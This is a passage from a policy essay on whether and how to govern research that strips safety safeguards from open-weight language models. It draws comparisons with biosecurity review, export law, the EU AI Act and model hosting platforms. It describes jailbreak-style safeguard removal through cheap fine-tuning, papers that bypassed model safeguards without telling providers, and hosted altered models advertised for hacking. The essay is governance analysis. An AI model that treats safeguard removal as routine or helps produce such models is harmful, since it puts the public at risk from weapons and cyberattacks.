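Secrecy has limits even in this favourable case. Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, which had been briefed, said he couldn't share the details but told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography was affected. This didn't reveal much, since those are the two main families that the new standards replace, but it came within about a day of the notice. DiMolfetta (2026) reports two problems that no delay can solve in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*. Adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, and some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure.

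Someone else may also find the weaknesses. Two companies found them separately within months of each other, and Anthropic points out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. It is therefore uncertain how much time the two companies have gained.

Researchers who find a new way to remove safeguards cannot count on similar conditions, because no standard exists to replace the broken safeguards and delaying disclosure can protect only models that have not been released.

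### Releasing in stages

GPT-2 is the best-known example of staged release in AI. OpenAI published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February 2019. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between releases, the company looked for misuse and worked with outside researchers who studied it. In November, it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

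A staged release protects people if misuse of the early versions is visible and the developer is prepared to stop releasing later ones. OpenAI could look for suspicious text online, but it couldn't see what people did with GPT-2 on their own computers. The approach also fails if someone else releases the next version first. Two students at Brown published a full-sized copy of GPT-2 in August 2019, three months before OpenAI released the original.

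Researchers who study safeguard removal could follow a similar schedule. They would publish the finding first, the method after developers had tested their next models, and the code last or never. They couldn't undo any of these releases, so they would have to decide in advance what evidence would make them stop.

### Access for some people only

Structured access means giving code, data or a model only to vetted users. It keeps the full research available to legitimate users, but it fails if one of them leaks the material, if the vetting is poor, or if anyone can get an equivalent elsewhere. Someone also has to run the system, and in the H5N1 dispute nobody had one ready.

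The most detailed recent proposal, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sorts new biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from it. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 1 is for data that would teach a model the general patterns of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Levels 2 and 3 cover data on properties such as host range and transmissibility, with Level 2 for viruses that could cause pandemics in animals and Level 3 for viruses likely to infect people. Level 4 is for data on variants more dangerous than their natural forms.

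Controls become stricter at each level. A data provider might log every download, watch for unusual behaviour or plant fake records that no legitimate project would need. The most sensitive data would stay in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where approved scientists run their code and take out only checked results. They couldn't take out the weights of a model trained there on high-hazard data. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records, though not for very large training runs.

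Some evidence suggests that controlling data would work. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect complex organisms, and the model predicted the fitness of human viruses poorly. When some of the proposal's authors later trained it on human viruses, it got better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. But the proposal assumes that a model needs closely related data to acquire a dangerous skill. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone, and that the levels in their proposal would need revision if models generalise well from such data.

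These controls would hinder capability training much more than safeguard removal. Someone who trains a model to design viruses needs data on viruses, while Liu and colleagues needed only 64 prompts from a public test to remove safeguards. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling the most dangerous data would make the open release of biological models less worrying. For general language models, the effect would depend on how much they had already learned from the public internet.

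### What authors report

Examples of careful disclosure may not be typical. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that presented AI agents for penetration testing (attacking a computer system to find its weaknesses). They found 35 of the papers through a database search and 19 by following citations of two early studies. They checked each paper against 11 criteria, such as whether it discussed misuse and whether it released its code.

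Thirty-one papers, or 57%, acknowledged that their system was dual-use, but only eight, or 15%, contained a concrete countermeasure. Happe and Cito counted three kinds of countermeasure as concrete: disclosing a weakness to the affected company, withholding or restricting the system for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specifically about AI attackers. If general security advice also counts, the share rises to about a third. Of the 31 papers that acknowledged dual use, 15 contained neither a concrete countermeasure nor general security advice.

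Papers that released their code or printed the prompts that drove the attacks were more likely to mention dual use (19 of 27) than papers that released neither (12 of 27). Almost all the authors (91%) described precautions for the experiment itself, such as running the agent in an isolated network. These precautions protect the laboratory and its immediate surroundings, but not the people whom a stranger might attack with the published system.

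Nine papers reported bypassing a model's safeguards to make it cooperate, and none mentioned telling the model's provider. Happe and Cito think researchers have come to see such bypasses as a routine step. They want a standard practice for reporting them that gives providers time to respond.

The survey covers only what papers report, so it would miss a private warning to a company or a team that withheld its code for safety without saying so. In 23 papers, there is no information about whether the code is available. On the most generous reading, which assumes all 23 teams withheld their code for safety, 70% of the papers had some countermeasure. Happe did the main classification of the papers. Two AI models also classified them as a check, and both researchers reviewed the disagreements. At least five of the 54 papers are the researchers' own work.

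Penetration-testing agents also differ from methods for removing safeguards, so the percentages may not carry over. But the fields overlap, since one surveyed paper gives a recipe for training capabilities in a dangerous field. It uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train a small model to gain higher privileges on Linux computers.

### Conference and journal rules

Most of the surveyed papers came out before security conferences tightened their rules. Happe and Cito compared six conferences' rules for 2026, and all six reserve the right to reject a paper over ethics. USENIX Security has the most demanding rules. Authors must identify who could be affected, weigh the harms and benefits, explain why they decided to go ahead, and either describe countermeasures or list the risks that remain. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS cover ethics in a sentence or two.

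Happe and Cito doubt that the new rules will change much, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing a danger without reducing it. They suggest conferences ask directly about the conditions of release and help for defenders.

The large AI conferences asked for less in their 2025 rules. NeurIPS required authors to complete a checklist that included questions about harmful uses and safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, but they could answer "no" if they gave a reason. ICML required a statement on the paper's wider impact, but offered a standard sentence for authors who saw nothing in particular to discuss. The ACL conferences on language technology required a limitations section, made an ethics statement optional, and used a checklist to ask whether authors had discussed risks. Reviewers at all three could refer a paper for a separate ethics review.

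None of these rules would clearly have stopped Liu and colleagues, whose paper discusses both its limitations and its ethics, from releasing their code. Timing is a bigger problem, because AI researchers usually post a paper online before or during peer review, often with the code. If a conference objects, it may be months too late.

Biology journals have a similar problem. On 30 September 2025, the World Health Organization brought together major scientific publishers, journal editors and a publisher of preprints (papers posted before peer review). According to WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*, journals already use author declarations, expert reviewers and procedures for escalating difficult cases. Participants said that publishers define dual-use research differently, that many researchers know little about it, and that authors can find other routes to publication. They wanted more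 consistent assessments, more expertise in new fields such as AI, and better handling of sensitive data and code.

### A hypothetical paper

Conferences and journals review a project when it is nearly over. The Meselson Center, a biosecurity group at the research organisation RAND, has designed a review that starts with the proposal. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) sets out this review for information hazards in biology, and uses the US government's 2024 definition of dual-use research of concern to identify the serious ones. Most of the review's questions would also work for AI.

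Suppose a university team wants to know whether reinforcement fine-tuning can remove a new open-weight model's safeguards. The developer has hardened the model, and no published attack works on it.

The team completes a first form along with its proposal. The form should take less than half an hour. The first question is whether the project might discover a new kind of hazard, create a new example of a known one or make an existing one worse. A team that answers "no" can skip the other questions about hazards. This team answers "yes", so it describes the information, the harm it might cause, who might use it and how severe the result could be. It also proposes precautions and a publication plan.

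A separate part of the form covers benefits. The developer could improve its next model, and other companies would learn not to rely on a defence that fails. The university's leaders approve the project on the condition that the altered model stays on a computer without internet access.

A second form is due within eight weeks of the project's start and no later than its midpoint. It requires more detail about how new and accessible the information is, and scores from 1 to 5 for likelihood ("almost no chance" to "almost certainly") and consequence ("negligible" to "catastrophic"). The scores on each scale are averaged and adjusted, and a grid converts the two results into a level of risk.

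| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Proceed, but publish without the hazardous details, such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Proceed, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

Suppose the attack works, and the team's scores are 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequence. Atanda and colleagues give an example with the same scores, which falls in the intermediate group. The team would publish that the defence failed and how often, but leave out the code, the settings and the altered model, which it could send to the developer privately. This is close to what OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

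A different reviewer might score the same paper much higher. The questions on consequences include whether anyone could prevent misuse, detect it early or trace it to a culprit. Nobody can do these things reliably when the model runs on a private computer, so the reviewer could easily defend a consequence score of 4. That score would push the paper towards the high-risk group, where even the finding would go only to selected people. Other developers, unaware of the finding, might then release models that depended on the same failed defence.

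The grid also handles rare disasters badly, as Atanda and colleagues warn. It can give the same likelihood score to a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance, although the expected harm is 100 times greater at 1%. If the hardened model contained enough knowledge to help someone make a biological weapon, the team would need to estimate that risk separately.

The team fills in both forms again at the end of the project, before publishing. If another group has released an equally effective attack in the meantime, withholding the code would protect very little, so the team could reasonably lower its scores. It should raise them if the model has turned out more capable than expected.

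An independent group of experts can advise on difficult cases, but the organisation's leaders choose whether to consult it, and they make the final decision. A university that adopted the framework would therefore be judging its own researchers' paper.

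## Who could enforce a dual-use rule for AI research

A university may need outside pressure to review its own researchers' papers strictly. In the life sciences, most of that pressure comes from the US government, which funds much of the research and can withdraw its funding. AI research is harder to control this way because companies fund much of it and authors post papers online before anyone reviews them, where readers in every country can get them the same day.

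| Lever | In the life sciences | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Agencies can refuse or withdraw grants | Public grants and computing time, which companies and hobbyists don't need |
| Institutional review | Biosafety committees and review entities | Company safety boards, and university boards that mainly protect human subjects |
| Journals | Editors can ask for changes before publication | Conferences, which often see a paper after it is online |
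| Control of materials | Permits for dangerous pathogens, screening of DNA orders | Export licences for advanced chips, checks by companies that rent out training |
| Export law | Licences for listed pathogens and related technology | Licences for chips, but not for published papers, code or weights |

### Money and local review

Most US rules on dangerous biology, including the July 2026 policy, bind institutions that take federal money. A similar rule for AI would not have covered several published reinforcement-learning attacks on safeguards, because OpenAI and Microsoft paid for their own studies and Cao worked as an independent researcher. The rule could cover university laboratories, but a professor can pay for a $9 or $42 training run without a grant. Few virologists could run a high-containment laboratory without one. Funding rules would have more effect on work with the largest models,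 because academics often need someone else's computers for it, and a government that lends them computing time could attach conditions.

Local review has a similar gap. A university's ethics board normally examines research on people, and a fine-tuning experiment usually involves none, so no committee sees it. Universities also employ biosafety officers who know the rules and can visit the laboratory, but AI has no comparable profession. Some companies have their own reviewers, such as the Safety Advisory Group that assessed gpt-oss, but they work for the company that wants to release the model.

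### Biology's record

Review in biology has covered very little research, even when backed by federal funding. The health department's panel under the 2017 framework reviewed only "a handful" of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged (Britschgi, 2025, *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*).

That could mean that few experiments were dangerous enough to need review. But the agencies that funded the work also chose which proposals the panel saw, and critics say they held back some that clearly qualified, including coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Richard Ebright, one of those critics, makes a similar complaint about the roughly 40 projects that NIH suspended in 2025. Hardly any involved viruses, and Britschgi quotes him as saying that the staff in charge of virology grants failed to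 report theirs. Ebright has opposed this research for years and can't prove the staff's motives. Still, the near absence of virology from a list of dangerous pathogen research suggests that something went wrong with the reporting.

An AI rule would depend on self-reporting even more heavily, since nobody outside a company knows which experiments it is running.

The best evidence on how people who apply such rules view them comes from a workshop in Reno, Nevada, on 10 and 11 October 2024. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes the workshop, where 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and scientists discussed the government's 2024 policy. The researchers invited participants through professional networks and chose them to represent different kinds of institution. Participants spoke anonymously in two plenary sessions and 16 small groups,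 and the researchers sorted more than 200,000 words of transcript by theme.

Most participants supported the policy's aims but doubted anyone could carry it out. They didn't know how to interpret its main terms. "How on earth are you defining 'directly'?" one asked, and another had the same trouble with "minor modification", the phrase officials had chosen to replace it. One participant pointed out that scientists at their university altered the host range of low-risk organisms "all the time", so a literal reading would send a lot of harmless work to review. Others couldn't tell what a risk mitigation plan should contain or who would judge it. One person who asked the White House for promised guidance on a related DNA policy learned that none was coming and that officials would like to hear what institutions did.

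Participants also expected people to get around the policy. One predicted that lead scientists would "become wordsmiths", describing their projects in ways that avoided the rules. Others noted that privately funded laboratories were exempt, and worried that risky work would move to countries with weaker oversight. Several called the policy performative, meaning it would produce paperwork and reassure the public without making anyone safer.

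The workshop can't show how common these views are, because the organisers picked the participants, and Gillum and colleagues don't count how many held each view. The policy never took effect, so the comments about evasion are predictions. Biosafety staff also have an interest in asking for more guidance and less paperwork. But the participants had worked with dual-use rules for years. If they couldn't tell what "directly" covers, a computer science department new to such rules would probably do worse. Their main request was for real cases that showed what officials were worried about. An AI rule could include such cases fairly easily, since researchers have already published several detailed methods for removing safeguards.

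### Export law and published research

Export control is the only means of enforcement that doesn't depend on funding. Dutch officials used it to require an export licence for Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript. The US rules are less restrictive. For most civilian technology, they don't apply to public information or software, meaning anything that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, including by downloading it from an open website. An author can also send a manuscript to a foreign editor without a licence if the aim is to publish it. A separate exclusion covers fundamental research, which is work that scientists ordinarily publish and on which they have accepted no commercial or national security restrictions.

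These rules favour full publication over cautious sharing. A team can post its whole method for removing safeguards online without a licence, but if the government ever put such methods on its control list, the team might need one to send the same file privately to three approved colleagues abroad, as the H5N1 researchers discovered.

The US has made at least one exception to its exclusion for published material that would suit AI quite well. Since 2020, the exclusion has not applied to computer files for making a gun if someone posts them online in a form that a 3D printer or similar machine can use directly. People can still publish written descriptions of how the gun works. A comparable exception for AI could cover altered weights and working code for removing safeguards, but not papers.

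Recent American policy has moved away from controlling model weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not weights that were already public. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule issued in November, formally rescinds it and notes that the government had never enforced it. The new rule is about hardware. It restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that rent out "significant volumes of compute" to companies based in China and certain other countries, and it requires licences to export advanced chips to five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Brazil.

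Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls on open-weight models can work only at the right chokepoints. Chips are a sensible chokepoint for training a new frontier model but a poor one for cheap fine-tuning, because a job that occupies one H100 for nine hours is far too small for chip controls to affect.

### What the US government can forbid people to publish

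American courts are very reluctant to let the government block a publication in advance, a practice called prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and held that any prior restraint faces a heavy presumption against its constitutionality.

The presumption against blocking publication isn't absolute. In 1979 a federal judge barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after other publications had printed similar information. The judge evidently thought a large enough danger could justify an order, but the order was useless once the information was available elsewhere. The case would be an awkward precedent for anyone trying to suppress one more way of removing a model's safeguards.

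The law on computer code is less settled. In 1999 an appeals court panel decided that the source code of an encryption program was speech, and that requiring a licence to post it was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. A different appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. Weights are further from ordinary speech, since they are billions of numbers that nobody reads. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether they are speech, but wants any licensing scheme to include First Amendment protections anyway. The Supreme Court has required such protections from film censors, who had to decide quickly and allow prompt review by a judge.

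A law that made researchers submit papers for approval would probably fail in court on First Amendment grounds. A law limited to working code or altered weights would have a better chance. The government has more freedom to attach conditions to its own grants, which helps explain why biology's binding rules depend so much on funding. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so a conference or website can reject any submission.

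### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union regulates models rather than papers. Its AI Act places duties on anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever they are based. Under a rough test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic unit of computing work. Providers of these models must document them for regulators and for companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

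Under the EU AI Act, developers of free and open-source models can skip the technical documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. This exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Their providers must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the models against hostile use, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced ones.

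That presumption may miss some capable open models. OpenAI spent 2.1 million hours of H100 time on training gpt-oss-120b. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at most at the precision normally used for training, which gives a ceiling of

2.1 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is slightly below the threshold, but the estimate leaves out any other computing that counts toward the total. Much larger open models, such as Kimi K3, are more likely to exceed it.

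People who alter a model have far fewer duties. The European Commission treats them as providers only when the alteration uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original, and even then they have to document only their own changes. For gpt-oss-120b, a third would be about 700,000 H100 hours, or $1.7 million at the rental price that Akgül and colleagues used. An attacker with the seven-figure budget that Wallace and colleagues imagined might reach that threshold, but every cheap recipe uses far less computing. Slaughter and May notes in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* that few modifications are likely to qualify for now, although the Commission expects more to do so in future.

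According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the core test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only indicative. Someone who spends a few dollars to make a powerful model comply with every dangerous request has arguably changed its systemic risk a great deal. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. For now, however, the Commission's account suggests that it won't treat such a person as a provider.

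The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could start enforcing them a year later. Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's new powers include demanding documents, evaluating models, ordering changes and having a model withdrawn (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

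The office is small for this job. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office can put pressure on a company that wants European customers, but much less on someone who uploads an altered model under a pseudonym. The Act also exempts models made solely for scientific research, and none of the duties above apply to publishing a method.

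The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists a recent amendment, in force since December 2026, banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who haven't consented. The ban depends on what a system produces, so it applies however cheaply someone made the system. The EU has no similar ban on systems that help with weapons or cyberattacks, and one would be harder to write because security staff and scientists have legitimate uses for much of the same output.

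### Screening preprints

Preprint servers are the one place that much AI research passes through before it spreads. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tested whether software could pick out worrying papers at that stage. They used only the titles and abstracts of 52,713 biology preprints posted on bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025. A keyword search for dangerous agents, techniques and policy terms kept 2,361 of them (4.5%).

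GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then scored the 1,000 most recent of these on 17 criteria taken partly from the 2024 US policy. Scores ran from 0 (no evidence of the concern) to 5 (explicit evidence). The model scored each paper three times, and a paper counted as flagged if its average on any criterion reached 3. In total, 232 papers (23.2%) were flagged.

That figure is easy to misread because the keyword search had already removed most papers. If the 1,000 papers are typical of the 2,361, the system would flag about 550 in all, roughly 1% of everything posted.

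The scores are also unreliable. When the same model scored the same papers again, its agreement with itself on the 17 criteria ranged from 0.33 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Only eight criteria reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the screened papers an average of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1, so the number flagged could depend heavily on which model judges them. Sharma and colleagues had no large set of human judgements to compare the scores with. They acknowledge that a flag shows what information is available and does not mean the paper is dangerous.

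They also scored 500 random papers from arXiv, the server where most AI preprints appear, and the average was 0.001. This was a check that the system ignores irrelevant papers. It is not evidence that AI preprints are safe, because the criteria are about pathogens and toxins, and a complete method for removing a model's safeguards would score close to zero.

A preprint server could write new criteria for AI papers. The relevant papers would be easy to find, since authors who remove safeguards usually say so in the title or abstract. Judging whether a method adds anything to what attackers already have would be much harder, because it takes an expert who knows which models have resisted which attacks. The most dangerous part may be the code, which authors normally keep on another site and can add weeks later.

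Some modest proposals from Sharma and colleagues would suit AI research better than automatic scoring. Authors could tick a box to declare dual-use content when they submit, and journals could publish the abstract openly but give the detailed methods only to researchers who identify themselves. A tick box would take almost no effort, though it relies on authors being honest. If arXiv refused a paper, its authors could post it on a personal website within minutes.

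### Releasing the weights

The kind of safeguard removal in these studies mostly starts with a downloaded model, so the developer's decision to release the weights is the most powerful point of control. It is also one of the few points of control that involve a small number of identifiable companies. A government could require developers to test models under hostile fine-tuning before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

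*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review of new frontier models exempts open-weight models from American companies. The review therefore leaves out the models whose release nobody can reverse. The White House also had no plans to publish the review's framework. Making the review mandatory for American companies would still not cover Chinese developers, who make the best open-weight models. The EU's rules do apply to those developers if they offer a model in Europe.

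### Hosting platforms

Most people who want an altered model can download one from Hugging Face. The site holds about 3 million models, and more than 200,000 companies rely on it. In September 2026 Nvidia announced that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will 'Remain an Open Platform'* that Nvidia's chief executive promised to keep the site open to everyone.

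Hugging Face already has a content policy that could apply. It bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) compared the policy with what was on the site in November. In July, more than 6,500 models, about 0.2% of the total, had labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Many were still there in November, including several that their makers advertised for offensive hacking. The makers of one said they had tested it by generating working ransomware.

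Hugging Face removed at least one altered model in early October, after its maker advertised it for cyberattacks. Other altered models by the same person stayed up, including another version of the same original. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it took down one and left the rest.

The word "designed" is part of the difficulty. A model that has stopped refusing will help with an attack, but its maker can say that it was meant for fiction, security testing or avoiding pointless refusals, and this may well be true. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that the process "turns a model into an answering machine" and does nothing else. If the site acts only on makers' descriptions, makers will soon learn to change them. A rule based on tests would be harder to evade. The site could measure how often a model complies with dangerous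 requests and how capable the original was, then restrict only altered versions of the strongest models.

Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but distinguishes this from offering the altered models to everyone. He is probably right that the difference matters. If Hugging Face removed these models, other sites would host some of them, but people without the skill to alter a model are also the least likely to search obscure sites for one. A platform can also act within hours and across borders, without a new law. The drawback is that a private company, soon to be part of the largest AI chipmaker, would decide which models the public can have.

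### Paid training and DNA orders

Companies that offer fine-tuning as a service can refuse a job or run a check like the one Huang and colleagues designed, but companies that rent out only the hardware usually can't see what a customer is training. A customer who wants to avoid the check can therefore rent hardware and run free training software on it. This takes more skill but not much more money, at least for smaller models.

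Screening synthetic DNA orders can stop a dangerous purchase whether the customer got help from an altered model, a textbook or nobody. For biological weapons, this makes it more robust than any rule about fine-tuning recipes. But American policy on screening has moved slowly. Britschgi reported that the White House missed an early August 2025 deadline to revise its rules on synthetic DNA and had still not revised them by mid-September. The leading AI companies were still asking Congress for mandatory screening in mid-2026.

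### Three possible rules

The simplest option is to have no special rule for fine-tuning research and rely on the controls on model releases, platforms and DNA synthesis. A second is to review only detailed methods and working code for removing safeguards. A third is to treat all reinforcement fine-tuning research as potentially dual-use and review it before publication.

| | No special rule | Review of detailed removal methods | Review of all reinforcement fine-tuning research |
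|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None | A method or code that stops a released model from refusing, whatever algorithm it uses | Any use of reinforcement learning to train an existing model |
| Reviewer | The authors | A funder's or conference's expert panel, with advice from the model's developer | A large new agency, or thousands of local committees |
| Cost | No paperwork, but some avoidable misuse | Delay for a small number of papers | Delay across much of ordinary AI research |
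| Likely evasion | None needed | Posting without review, or describing the work as something else | Using another training method, publishing abroad or not publishing |

The third option is the weakest, even for someone very worried about misuse. It would cover maths tutors and coding assistants but miss abliteration and supervised fine-tuning, and researchers could escape it by switching to a method like that of Akgül and colleagues.

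A dual-use rule would burden researchers mostly through delay. Suppose they start 10,000 projects covered by the rule each year, a purely illustrative number, and fill in a half-hour form for each, like the one from Atanda and colleagues. The forms would take 5,000 hours a year, or about three people working full time. But if one project in ten went to a board that took 90 days, as the new US biology board may, 1,000 teams a year would each lose three months. Many teams would publish elsewhere instead, and Sharma and colleagues count fewer than 25 countries with formal dual-use oversight even in biology.

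Reviewing only detailed methods for removing refusals would involve far fewer papers. The trigger for review would also be clearer than most in biology, because authors usually measure the refusal rate before and after training, and reviewers can easily check whether the paper includes the method. Some authors would relabel their work as "reducing unnecessary refusals", which is a real research topic, so reviewers would need to check whether the model also stopped refusing dangerous requests. They would also need a quick way to clear methods that add nothing new, or they would spend most of their time on minor variations of old attacks.

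Such a review would have to be enforced through grant conditions and conference rules, since courts would probably strike down an American law requiring it for papers. It could bind a university team that wants federal money or a place at a major conference, but a company that funds its own research or an independent researcher who publishes on a personal website could ignore it.

Having no special rule looks better the more attackers already have to work with and the stronger the other controls are. Attackers already have a lot, but the other controls are patchy. The US doesn't review open-weight releases, the EU's duties exclude nearly everyone who modifies a model, and Hugging Face enforces its policy inconsistently. Improving any of these controls would also reduce the harm from recipes that are already public, which reviewing new papers can't do.
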